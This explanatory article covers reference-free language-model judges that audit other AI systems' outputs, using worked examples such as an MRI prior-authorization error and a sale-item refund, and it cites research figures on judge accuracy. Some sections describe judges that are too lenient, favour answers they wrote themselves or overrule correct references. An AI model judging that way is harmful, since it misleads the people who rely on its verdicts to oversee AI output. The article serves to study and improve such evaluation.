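# Reference-free AI judges: when people can audit the judge instead of checking every output

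## What a reference-free judge is and how it changes the reviewer's job

A reference-free judge is an automated evaluator, usually a language model, that decides whether another AI system's output is acceptable without a correct answer to compare it with. Organisations use these judges when an AI system produces more than their staff can read. If the judge is good enough, people can audit the judge instead of checking every output. How good it needs to be depends on which mistakes it makes and what its owners do with its verdicts.

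*Mission-Critical Evals at Scale* (Lovejoy, 2025) gives an example of the kind of mistake a judge has to catch. Christopher Lovejoy is a doctor turned engineer at Anterior, whose software helps American health insurers decide whether to approve a treatment before the patient gets it, a step called prior authorization. The software uses a patient's medical record to answer questions from a guideline. One question was whether the patient had had a previous brain MRI "suspicious" for multiple sclerosis. The AI answered yes and cited a scan with bright areas in three parts of the brain's white matter, which the record described as consistent with multiple sclerosis.

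That reads well but is wrong, because the patient already had a confirmed diagnosis, and a doctor who calls a finding suspicious implies that nobody has confirmed the disease yet. To see the error, a reader has to know both that convention and the diagnosis. Lovejoy supposes that a mistake like this turns up once in 1,000 or once in 10,000 cases. At 100,000 cases a day, that would be 10 to 100 mistakes daily.

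### Why reviewing a fixed share stops working

Anterior began with human review, and Lovejoy uses a staffing example to show the consequences. The figures are illustrative round numbers and assume that one clinician can do 100 reviews a day.

| Decisions per day | Share reviewed | Reviews per day | Clinicians needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 5 |
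| 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 | 50 |

Fifty clinicians would have outnumbered Anterior's entire staff at the time. Reviewing only 5% of decisions brings the team back to five people, but only until volume grows tenfold again. It also leaves 9,500 of the 10,000 daily decisions unread, with no indication of which are wrong. If the 5% is chosen at random, reviewers can estimate the overall error rate, but the estimate is poor when errors are rare. At one error per 1,000 decisions, 500 reviews a day will find one error every two days on average. Lovejoy therefore still needs to know which cases people should review and how the system did on the others.

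Under the proposal, the judge reads every output and people read a chosen part. Each human verdict settles that case and also tests the judge, which has already given its own verdict on the same output. Lovejoy calls this "validating the validator". The phrase echoes *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), which warns that evaluators built from language models inherit the problems of the models they evaluate. For example, a model that doesn't know how doctors use the word "suspicious" could make the MRI mistake when writing and then approve it when judging.

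Some teams already work this way. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of deployed AI agents, asked practitioners how they evaluate their systems. Of the 31 who answered, 74% relied on people checking outputs and 52% used language-model judges. In the study's interviews, every team with a judge also used human review, and the teams described in detail sent low-confidence cases to experts and randomly sampled the high-confidence ones. Lovejoy reports that Anterior reviews tens of thousands of cases with fewer than ten clinical experts, while a competitor hired over 800 nurses. Lovejoy doesn't say how long Anterior takes to review that many cases, so the comparison only suggests that its approach needs fewer reviewers.

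### What the judge has to go on

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output under evaluation, C is whatever else the judge receives, and ŷ is the verdict. In practice, judges differ mostly in C, which can hold three different things.

A reference answer is a known correct answer to the task. For the MRI question, it would be "no", with the explanation that the findings reflect established disease. Source material is what the output was supposed to respect, such as the medical record and the guideline in this example, or a set of retrieved passages or a company's returns policy in others. A rubric is the written criteria for the assessment. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, define it as a list of criteria with a description of each level of performance.

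These give three basic set-ups, and a rubric can accompany any of them.

- Comparison with a reference answer. The judge sees that the AI wrote "yes" where the correct answer is "no". This is close to clerical work.
- Judging with source material but no reference answer. The judge gets the record and the guideline and has to find the earlier diagnosis itself, then see why it matters.
- Judging the output alone. The judge gets the question and the answer. It can assess whether the answer is plausible, and the MRI answer is very plausible.

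Judging with source material and judging the output alone are both reference-free, but they differ greatly in what they can detect. Even judging with good source material is limited because, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out, an answer can be faithful to a source that is itself wrong.

Some judges work without reference answers because none are available when an output has to be judged. At Anterior, a clinician marks an answer as wrong and writes down why, and the team turns that critique into a reference answer. These references are useful for testing the next version of the software on old cases, but they arrive too late for a live one. In other settings, nobody could write one answer that is correct for everyone. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes work at Meta on AI agents that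 answer customers on behalf of many different merchants. "We ship to that address in three days" may be true for one merchant and made up for another, and a judge can't tell which without that merchant's shipping policy.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates code-based graders from model-based and human ones. When a program can check an output, for example by running the tests on a piece of software, no judge is needed, because the program is fast, cheap and consistent. Judges are for tasks where many different answers would be acceptable.

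Evaluation without references is fairly recent. Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, score a text by its overlap with a reference text, so they work poorly for open-ended questions. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick the better of two chatbot answers and compared its choices with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures for first-turn answers fell to 66% and 63%.

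This result concerns which of two chat answers people prefer, and it may not hold for other tasks. In a small mathematics test in the same study, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but seeing the wrong answer misled it. When it first wrote its own solution and used that as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. Models have improved a lot since then, but their agreement with people still depends heavily on the task. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested newer judges on research reports, surveys and other outputs averaging over 9,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Without a rubric or reference, GLM-5.1 matched the expert judgments about 61% of the time, and a reference raised that only to 65%.

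### Three verdict formats

A judge can give a score for each criterion, choose between two outputs, or pass or fail a single output.

Scores per criterion give the most detail. A support reply might get one score for accuracy and another for tone, so the team can see what to fix. Rao and Callison-Burch allow yes-or-no criteria, ordered scales and unordered categories in one rubric. They also let the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion, which seems wise because the necessary fact is often missing. A judge's exact score on a scale can be unreliable, though. On their set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, the judge Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference score exactly on only 38–58% of ratings for the four criteria with ordered scales, although it was within one step on 85–93%. It matched 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the single yes-or-no criterion. One criterion is too few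 to prove that yes-or-no questions are easier for judges, but the results on scales are a reason for caution about acting on the difference between a 3 and a 4.

Choosing between two outputs suits the comparison of two systems or two versions of one system, but it fits the reviewer's problem badly because a live system usually produces one answer per case. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) make this objection in the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* and study the scoring of single outputs instead. Also, the better of two answers may still be wrong.

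Pass or fail is the format closest to the reviewer's decision, which is whether to release an output. A threshold turns a score into a pass or a fail. Anterior's evaluator, for instance, grades its confidence in each answer, and a threshold converts that grade into a prediction of the right answer.

### The judge's verdict against the human verdict

When a judge has passed or flagged each output and a human assessor has ruled on the same outputs, every output falls into one of four cells. The counts in the table are reconstructed from percentages published in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026). In that test, six question-answering systems gave 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged each answer using the retrieved material but no reference answer. An answer key computed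 from 45,441 device records took the place of the human assessor.

| | Human verdict (here, the key): faulty | Human verdict (here, the key): sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the output | 3,285 | 307 | 3,592 |
| Judge passes the output | 321 | 617 | 938 |
| Total | 3,606 | 924 | 4,530 |

The judge flags 3,285 of the 3,606 faulty outputs, an error recall of 91%. It also flags 307 of the 924 sound outputs, a false alarm rate of 33%. Of the 938 outputs it passes, 321 are faulty, so the error rate among passed outputs is 34%.

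In all three, the judge is meant to detect errors. This matters because "recall" alone can refer to opposite things. Luo and Gao count a defect as the positive case for some of their metrics and a successful conversation for others, which is reasonable for their purposes. They also found that their human labels needed correcting. When people supply the standard, some of the judge's apparent mistakes will actually be human mistakes.

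The judge agreed with the answer key on 86% of answers and caught nine in ten errors, but a third of the answers it passed were wrong. About 80% of all the answers were wrong, so the few errors it missed made up a large part of what it passed. The test was also hard, because many questions asked for a median or a maximum across the literature, which eight retrieved passages can't establish. When given the answer key, the same judge got 99.4% of its verdicts right.

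### Three roles for a judge

When people say that a judge "works", they may mean any of three things. It can replace the reviewer, so that outputs it passes go out unread. It can choose what the reviewer reads. Or it can estimate the system's overall quality. Anterior uses its evaluator in all three ways. The team orders the review queue by the evaluator's confidence grades and uses its predicted answers to keep a running estimate of performance. Once they trusted the evaluator, they began sending high-confidence results straight to the customer.

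A judge can do well in one role and badly in another. In Han and colleagues' test, the judge estimated that 20.8% of the answers were correct, and the true figure was 20.4%. The estimate was close only by luck, because the 307 correct answers that the judge rejected nearly balanced the 321 wrong ones that it accepted. It would have been useless as a replacement for the reviewer, since it would have thrown out a third of the correct answers, and a third of the answers it released would have been wrong.

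An equation from Luo and Gao shows how much luck was involved. If *p* is the true share of faulty outputs, *R* the error recall and *F* the false alarm rate, then the share that the judge flags is, on average,

*F* + (*R* − *F*) × *p*.

If a judge flags 91.1% of faulty outputs (*R*) and 33.2% of sound ones (*F*), the share of outputs it flags equals the true share of faulty outputs (*p*) only when about 79% are faulty. In Han and colleagues' test, 79.6% of outputs were faulty.

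The same judge, with the same two rates, might instead be used on a much better system that gets 95% of its answers right. Of 1,000 outputs, 50 are then faulty. The judge flags about 361 outputs, including 46 of the 50 faulty ones. A random sample of 361 would include only about 18, so the judge is now useful for choosing which outputs to read. Of the roughly 639 outputs it passes, four or five are wrong. That error rate of 0.7% might justify releasing them unread, depending on how much harm an error would do. But the judge's flags can no longer be used to estimate the system's error rate, because it flags 36% of outputs when only 5% are faulty.

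In practice, the two rates may not carry over exactly. Luo and Gao advise remeasuring them after any change to the product, its traffic, the guidelines, the judge's prompt or the underlying model.

Estimates are also used to compare systems, and there the judge's mistakes may not cancel out, even roughly. In Han and colleagues' test, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight judge, saw only questions and answers. It gave first place to the system that answered from memory, which was right 4.2% of the time, the lowest rate of the six systems. The judge accepted 91.3% of that system's wrong answers.

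Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects to how teams usually replace expert raters with a judge. A team collects some expert ratings, finds that the judge agrees with them above some threshold, and then relies on the judge alone. Kim argues that high agreement doesn't show that the judge and the experts are rating the same thing, and that an average hides large differences between kinds of question. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which chance-corrected agreement between experts and judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions, where 1 is perfect agreement.

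Kim would keep the human ratings as the quantity to estimate. The judge rates every output, people rate a subsample drawn with probabilities the investigator controls, and the judge's ratings help estimate how people would have rated the rest. This design is sound for estimating overall quality even if the judge is mediocre, though a poor judge saves few human reviews. A clinic or an insurer can't use it to decide whether a particular answer can go out unread.

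## What the judge must be shown when there is no correct answer

Without a reference answer, a judge depends on its source material and its own knowledge, and either can be inadequate. In the MRI case, the patient's record contains the earlier diagnosis, but the judge must rely on its own knowledge of how doctors use the word "suspicious".

### Why a better model can't replace a missing source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from RAGTruth, a collection of AI answers in which people have marked the errors. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. A judge read this answer three times without the passages and found nothing wrong. That is understandable, since a system should decline to guess when it lacks the information.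 But the first passage gave a range of $100–300 per square foot, possibly rising to $400–500. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the answer and cited that range.

If the passages had contained nothing about cost, the same answer would have been right. A judge that isn't shown the passages gets the same input in both cases, so it can't tell the right answer from the wrong one. If the passages do give a price in 30% of such cases, the best it can do is pass every answer of this kind and be wrong 30% of the time. Knowing about building costs wouldn't help, because the answer is a claim about what these three passages contain.

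Kumar and colleagues also put this formally. Let *w* be the material that the output *y* had to respect, and let *a*(*y*, *w*) be whether the output is acceptable. The judge receives some reduced version of the material, *h*(*w*). It can be right every time only if

*h*(*w*) = *h*(*w*′) implies *a*(*y*, *w*) = *a*(*y*, *w*′) for every *y*.

The condition means that if two sets of material look the same to the judge, the correct verdict must be the same for both. When the judge gets no source material, all sets look the same, so the condition fails if any output would be right for one set and wrong for another. The condition allows *h* to leave out a great deal, as long as what it leaves out never changes the correct verdict.

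This argument applies to errors whose evidence is in the source. A judge might use its own knowledge to catch many other errors, such as a miscalculation or a false statement about accounting rules.

### Judging from the model's own knowledge

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025, revised April 2026) tested the limits of that knowledge. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers. One asks how an accounting standard treats short-term leases, and a follow-up asks how a particular telephone lease would affect a set of accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, the chatbot test that Zheng and colleagues used, after correcting its reference answers.

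Six models answered all 200 questions, and three experts assessed each of the 1,200 responses. The experts marked a response as wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers set aside the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict. They call the resulting set of expert judgments VERDICTS.

Five of the six models then judged responses, either with no reference answer or with their own answer or the human one as the reference. They either ruled on a single response or picked the correct one from a pair. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

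| Reference given to GPT-4o | Pairs: questions it could answer | Pairs: questions it could not | Single responses: questions it could answer | Single responses: questions it could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Human answer | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

When GPT-4o judged pairs using its own answers as references, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it could not. With a human reference, its kappa on the questions it could not answer was 0.83, so the low score came mostly from lacking a correct answer rather than from the questions being harder to grade.

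These results also suggest a limit to the method that helped GPT-4 in Zheng and colleagues' mathematics test, where the judge wrote its own solution first. This seems to help when the solution is right, but if it is wrong, the judge compares the output with a mistake.

The single-response columns matter more to someone who wants to stop reading every output, and they are less encouraging. Without a reference, GPT-4o reached only 0.46 even on questions it could answer, and none of the five judges got above 0.18 on questions they couldn't answer. The judges were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, which is a reason not to use the same model to produce and judge outputs.

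A judge that has neither a reference answer nor the knowledge to check a response often scores too generously. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found this in experiments in three languages. Adding a reference changed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and comparison with a subset of human annotations showed that the changes were generally improvements. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports a similar tendency in 12 judges that rated single responses, whose scores clustered near the top of the scale because most responses look good when there is nothing to compare them with.

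### Do newer judges have the same problem?

The judges in *No Free Labels* are old. GPT-4o, the best of them on the finance questions, answered 68% correctly, and a current model would probably do much better. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat with newer judges. It begins with a simple model in which a judge with no reference, rubric or source material solves the question itself and accepts an output that matches its solution.

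Suppose a question has *k* possible answers and the judge solves it with probability *c*. The judge then accepts a correct output with probability *c*. It accepts a wrong output only if it has made the same mistake. If its mistakes spread evenly over the *k* − 1 wrong answers, this happens with probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1). From these two rates comes the AUC, the chance that the judge scores a random correct output above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half:

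AUC = ½ × [1 + *c* − (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1)].

The formula gives an AUC of 0.5, no better than a coin toss, when the judge solves questions no more often than a random guesser would (*c* = 1/*k*). When answers are free text, two wrong answers rarely coincide and the formula approaches (1 + *c*)/2. Chen and colleagues treat these values as a ceiling. Models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes, so a judge will accept more wrong outputs than the formula assumes.

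In these measurements, both models judged better on the questions they were better at solving. Claude Sonnet solved 27% of five-option research mathematics questions, where guessing would give 20%, and its AUC as a judge was 0.49. On factual questions it solved 57% and its AUC was 0.74. DeepSeek-V4-flash solved 73% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and its AUC was 0.76. On the mathematics questions it solved 8% and its AUC was 0.31. The 8% is a lower bound, because three-quarters of its attempts hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

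Claude Haiku's AUC on GPQA was 0.79, above the formula's ceiling of 0.69. This may be because a judge can score well by noticing which questions are hard and marking down every answer to them. When the researchers compared only right and wrong answers to the same factual question, Claude Sonnet's AUC dropped from 0.86 to 0.74, but they had no such comparison for GPQA. DeepSeek-8B, by contrast, solved 37% of GPQA, well above the 25% expected from guessing, yet its AUC was only 0.48. On this account, then, a judge needs to be able to solve some of the questions, but that ability isn't enough.

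Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the account has a limited scope. Checking is sometimes much easier than solving, for example when an answer has the wrong units or one step of a written proof fails. A rubric or source can also give the judge a standard that doesn't depend on solving the problem.

### How much the source material adds

To measure how much the source helps, Kumar and colleagues ran the same judge with and without it, keeping the prompt and scoring the same. In one test, three judges assessed 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, where people had labelled whether a document supports each claim. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of error recall and the share of sound outputs that the judge passes, so chance is 0.5.

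The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Claude Opus 4.8 cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash but scored almost no higher in either condition. The three judges are too close in ability to show how a much stronger model would do without the document. It might recognise more of the false claims from memory, but it still couldn't answer the second-floor question.

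The researchers all work at one company, Hosho. They wrote down numerical predictions before running their experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met their standard and 50 went in the predicted direction. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm the dates. Most of the failures came from trying to derive exact effects from a theory of regulation. The most relevant result here, that judges do better with the source than without it, held up repeatedly.

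One result seems to contradict the finding that judges are too generous. On FRANK, a collection of news summaries, the judge without the article caught 93% of the faulty sentences but also flagged 80% of the sound ones. With the article, it caught 84% and wrongly flagged 31%, so the article mainly reduced false flags. The judge probably flagged so many sentences without the article because it had a list of error types to look for and the researchers counted any error it reported in any of three runs. A judge that lacks the evidence may lean towards passing or flagging depending on how it is prompted, so its flag rate alone doesn't show whether it has the evidence it needs.

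Adding more judges doesn't make up for a missing source either. *JuryProbe* (2026) tested panels of judges on deliberately corrupted claims. The panels wrongly agreed to accept 15.9% of the claims in which a number had been changed. That rate fell to zero when the same judges saw trusted evidence.

The source helps less when it is long or when the judge has trouble using it. On summaries of long documents in another collection, HaluEval, the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. On translations out of English, the share of errors found fell by 7 to 11 points when the judge saw the source.

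Source material also lets a judge assess only some aspects of an output. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a policy assistant for students. A GPT-5.4 judge saw the passages the assistant had retrieved and scored its answers from 0 to 2. The judge averaged 1.67 for whether answers stuck to the passages, close to the human average of 1.63. It averaged 1.44 for correctness, while people averaged 1.24, and agreement was low (kappa 0.14). The researchers attribute this to the leniency of language-model judges. Another possible cause is that the passages were sometimes incomplete or irrelevant. In the second-floor example, the system had the right passage but overlooked it. If retrieval had missed that passage, a judge shown the same three passages as the system could not have noticed that it was missing.

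### Which parts of the source to show

A complete patient record or policy manual may be too long or too expensive to show the judge every time. On 166 answers from RAGTruth, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw the full source. It also raised more false alarms, 3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36, so the result failed the criterion the researchers had set. When the judge saw everything except those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled.

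Giving the judge the wrong source does much more damage than giving it too much material. Hiding the right source among up to ten irrelevant documents lowered the judge's recall by 2 to 5 points. Replacing the right source with another question's source raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, which is worse than giving the judge no source. On long documents, asking the judge to summarise the source before ruling lowered its accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the summaries were faithful.

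If a program selects the judge's passages, the judge's owners should check that program too. They should also give the judge every rule the output had to follow, since these can be scattered across system prompts and policy documents that a typical judge is never given.

### When the system acts on the judge's feedback

A judge that lacks the material it needs can do more harm when a system automatically revises its outputs based on the judge's feedback. Kumar and colleagues tested this on IFEval, whose instructions contain constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, wrote 1,080 responses that met 84% of their constraints. A judge then criticised each response, and the models revised their own work.

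| Feedback before the revision | Constraints met afterwards |
|---|---|
| From a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| None, only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| From a judge that also saw the instruction | 88% |
| A correct list of the failed constraints | 90% |

With feedback from the judge that saw only the response, the models fixed 90 constraints and broke 331. With no feedback, they fixed 98 and broke 56. So the feedback didn't help them find real problems, and it led them to change things that were fine. Repeating the process made matters worse, and in a three-round run on 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 68%.

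This is an extreme case, because few people would deploy a judge that can't see what the user asked for. The researchers therefore also showed a judge the request without its constraints, as if those were in a separate system prompt. One round of its feedback still lowered the score by 8 points. In a question-answering test where the judge lacked only the source, correct answers fell from 77% to 73%, but they fell to 74% with a bare instruction to revise, so the judge's feedback may not have added to the harm. Stronger models might also ignore bad criticism more often than the small ones did. Even so, it is better to send the outputs such a judge flags to a person than straight back to the system.

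### Would reference answers solve the problem?

Reference answers work well when they are correct and the question has one right answer. Human references improved every judge in *No Free Labels*, and Han and colleagues' judge was almost always right once it had the answer key. But reference answers have four drawbacks for an organisation with thousands of new cases a day.

The first problem is the time it takes to write reference answers. Krumdick and colleagues' experts spent about an hour writing, cleaning up and verifying each finance question and its answer. At that rate, references for 10,000 cases a day would take 1,250 people working eight hours each, which defeats the purpose of having a judge. Checking a model's draft takes less time. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its verified answers worked nearly as well as human references, with an average kappa of 0.61 against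 0.69. Somebody still has to check each draft, so this suits a test set better than live traffic.

References can also be wrong. GPT-4 wrote the original references for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, and 15 of the 40 were incorrect or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. To test the effect of bad references, Krumdick and colleagues edited good ones to reach a false conclusion. The judges' average kappa fell to 0.21, below the 0.46 they reached with no reference. A reference taken from an unrelated question did not cause this drop, presumably because the judges could see that it was irrelevant.

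A correct reference can also mislead a judge if the task has many acceptable answers. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge human-written summaries as references for the news summaries in FRANK, and correct answers for short factual questions in HaluEval. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| What the judge saw besides the output | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
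| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

On the news summaries, showing the judge the reference alone didn't help, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. This is probably because two good summaries of an article include different facts, so the judge flags sentences that the article supports but the reference omits. On the factual questions, a correct output mostly repeats the reference, so the comparison is easy. The results in each half of the table come from one collection and one judge, but the pattern held when the researchers repeated the runs.

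Some judges don't follow the reference when it conflicts with their own answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to questions from four collections with false ones. They told 13 judges to grade by the reference, so an output that matched the false reference should have counted as correct. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Most of the mistakes were rejections of outputs that matched the reference. The problem almost disappeared when the false reference matched the judge's own answer.

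Lee and colleagues conclude that even strong judges are vulnerable, but their figures suggest the problem is shrinking. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any test. Qwen-3-30B lost up to 49.3 points, and the version that reasons before answering lost up to 13.8. For GPT-4o, a firmer instruction to follow the reference cut the loss on science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, while asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.2.

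A judge can be right to ignore a reference. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges identify a wrong reference, overrule it and grade the response correctly. Ignoring the reference is riskier when it is right and the judge relies on wrong or outdated information, or when an organisation's rule differs from common practice. For example, a judge that applies a 30-day returns period might reject an answer that correctly states a shop's 10-day policy. Lee and colleagues studied only reference answers, but it would be sensible to test whether a judge follows unusual source material as well.

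### A test to run before relying on the judge

Writing references for every output is impractical, but people can write them for a sample and use them to check whether the judge can work without references. Kranti and Vajjala recommend this kind of calibration. For tasks with one right answer, it could work as follows.

1. Draw a random sample of real tasks and have an expert write or verify a reference answer for each.
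2. Have the judge do the tasks itself, several times each, with the source material it will have in use but without the system's output or the reference. Grade its answers against the references, and count an attempt that never reaches an answer as a failure.
3. Have the judge rule on the system's outputs twice, once with the reference and once without.
4. Compare the two sets of verdicts, separately for tasks the judge could do and tasks it could not.

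The second step is cheap, and it can overturn assumptions about which model to use. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) had two models attempt four programming tasks three times each and ran hidden tests on their solutions. On a task about merging overlapping intervals, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded once in three attempts, while the smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time. As a judge, Opus 4.8 then gave full marks to a program that merged intervals that don't touch, and it cited the faulty line as a strength. The trial cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for Haiku. Four tasks is a very small sample, but the result fits what Chen and colleagues found on other material. It also shows why a general benchmark score is a poor substitute for trying the judge on the actual work. Benchmark scores can also overstate a judge's ability: Claude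 Sonnet's score on GPQA fell from 84% to 63% when Chen and colleagues counted its unfinished attempts.

In the third step, an expert should first examine each verdict that changes from pass to flag when the judge is shown the reference. Unless the reference is wrong, each of these marks an error that the judge would have missed in use. If they cluster in one type of task, the judge may need more source material for it, and a person should keep reading those outputs until the added material fixes the problem. If few verdicts change and the judge could do most of the tasks, it is ready for a proper comparison with human assessors.

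For summaries, support replies and other tasks with many acceptable outputs, a reference could make the judge worse, as it did on the news summaries. For these tasks, the useful test is to compare the judge's verdicts with and without the source. If the verdicts hardly change without the source, the judge is probably not using it.

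## Setting up a judge whose verdicts can be checked

Suppose a customer buys a jacket for £80 in an online shop's sale. It arrives on 3 March, and on 20 March the customer asks for a refund because it doesn't fit. The shop's AI replies that this is within the 30-day return period, so "we'll refund the full £80 to your card". The reply is wrong because the shop gives only an exchange or store credit for sale items. A hurried reader could easily miss the mistake, because the 30-day return period is a real rule.

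A judge that sees the policy and the order record has the information it needs to catch this. Its owners still have to decide exactly what to ask it and how to tell if it makes mistakes.

### What to give to code

Deciding whether a reply is acceptable involves several smaller questions. A short program can check whether the customer is within 30 days and whether the amount matches the order. A person or a model has to read the reply to check whether it promises anything the policy forbids or refuses anything the policy allows.

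Code can also prepare facts for the judge, which helps with conditional rules because they are hard to judge from the reply alone. If the policy says "for sale items, offer store credit" and a reply doesn't mention store credit, the reply may have broken the rule, or the jacket may have been full price. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, left conditional rules out of an experiment for this reason. In the refund case, a program can look up the order and give the judge the facts that the jacket was a sale item and was delivered 17 days ago.

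An evaluation can be split into too many scores or judges. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a practitioner's guide based on work with over 30 companies, warns against dashboards full of 1–5 scores that nobody knows how to act on. It recommends starting with one pass-or-fail decision by the expert whose judgment matters most, and adding specialised judges only for problems that turn up.

### A short specification

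In the same guide, the expert writes a critique with every verdict, detailed enough for a new employee to follow. The rule of thumb is to start with about 30 examples and continue until no new kinds of failure appear. The critiques then become examples in the judge's prompt. They also reveal borderline cases. At the software company Honeycomb, the expert, Phillip Carter, read the judge's reasoning and realised that he had been treating some edge cases inconsistently.

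For the refund replies, the result might look like this.

| Part | Instruction to the judge |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether the reply keeps to the refund policy. Ignore tone, spelling and length. |
| Material | The numbered policy, the customer's message, the order record, the reply, and the number of days since delivery. |
| Fail | The reply promises something the policy does not allow, refuses something it grants, or misstates a condition. |
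| Borderline cases | Offering to ask a manager about an exception passes. Promising the exception fails. Leaving out a rule number passes. If the order record lacks a fact you need, answer "cannot assess". |
| Output | List every promise, refusal and condition in the reply. For each, quote the reply, then quote the rule or record that settles it. Give a one-sentence reason, then the verdict: pass, flag or cannot assess. |

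The judge's verdict on the jacket reply could then be:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Quote from the reply | "we'll refund the full £80 to your card" |
| Quote from the policy | Rule 2: "Sale items can be exchanged or returned for store credit only." |
| Quote from the record | "Sale item: yes" |
| Reason | The reply promises a card refund, but the policy allows only an exchange or store credit for this item. |
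| Verdict | Flag |

A program can confirm that the quoted words occur in the reply, the policy and the record. If they don't, or if the output doesn't follow the format, the case should go to a person and never count as a pass. Deciding whether rule 2 applies still takes judgment, but a person can do it in a few seconds.

This judge gives quotes both when it fails a reply and when it passes one, whereas many judges have to justify only the failures. Passes need quotes too because, outside an audit, nobody will read the faulty replies that pass. The quotes show an auditor which rule the judge relied on, but they don't show a promise that the judge overlooked, so the auditor still has to read the reply itself.

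### Reasons first, then the verdict

The specification puts the verdict last because a language model writes from left to right. If the verdict comes first, the model can only use the reasons to justify it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, measured the effect of this order on a judge that scored 54 software directories from 1 to 5. Over four rounds of rewriting the rubric, exact agreement with the reference scores went from 46% to 43%. Moving the reasons ahead of the score, with the rubric unchanged, raised agreement to 52%.

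That is a gain of five directories out of 54, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Also, engineers scored only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to their scores labelled the other 39. Still, changing the order takes no extra work and seems unlikely to do harm.

Wahi's experience is stronger evidence for keeping the tuning cases separate. A version of the judge tuned on the 15 directories agreed with their scores 80% of the time, but only 52% of the time on all 54. If its verdicts on the 15 stayed the same, it agreed on only about 41% of the other 39. Some of the drop may come from the different source of the labels, but a prompt adjusted until it gets particular cases right will nearly always look better on those cases.

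The team should therefore split the human-labelled cases into separate sets before anyone writes a prompt. Some cases can serve as examples in the prompt, and others can be used to try out revisions. The rest form the validation set, which stays untouched until the prompt is final. If the validation results lead to another revision, that set has become a tuning set and the team needs a new validation set.

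### Swapping the order

When a judge compares two answers, their order shouldn't matter. People can test this without human labels by running each comparison twice and swapping the answers the second time. If the judge picks a different answer after the swap, at least one of its verdicts is wrong.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran this test on 21 judges with built-in reasoning switched off. On MT-Bench, the set of chatbot answers that Zheng and colleagues used, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no overall preference for either position, while Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. The median judge changed its choice on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers.

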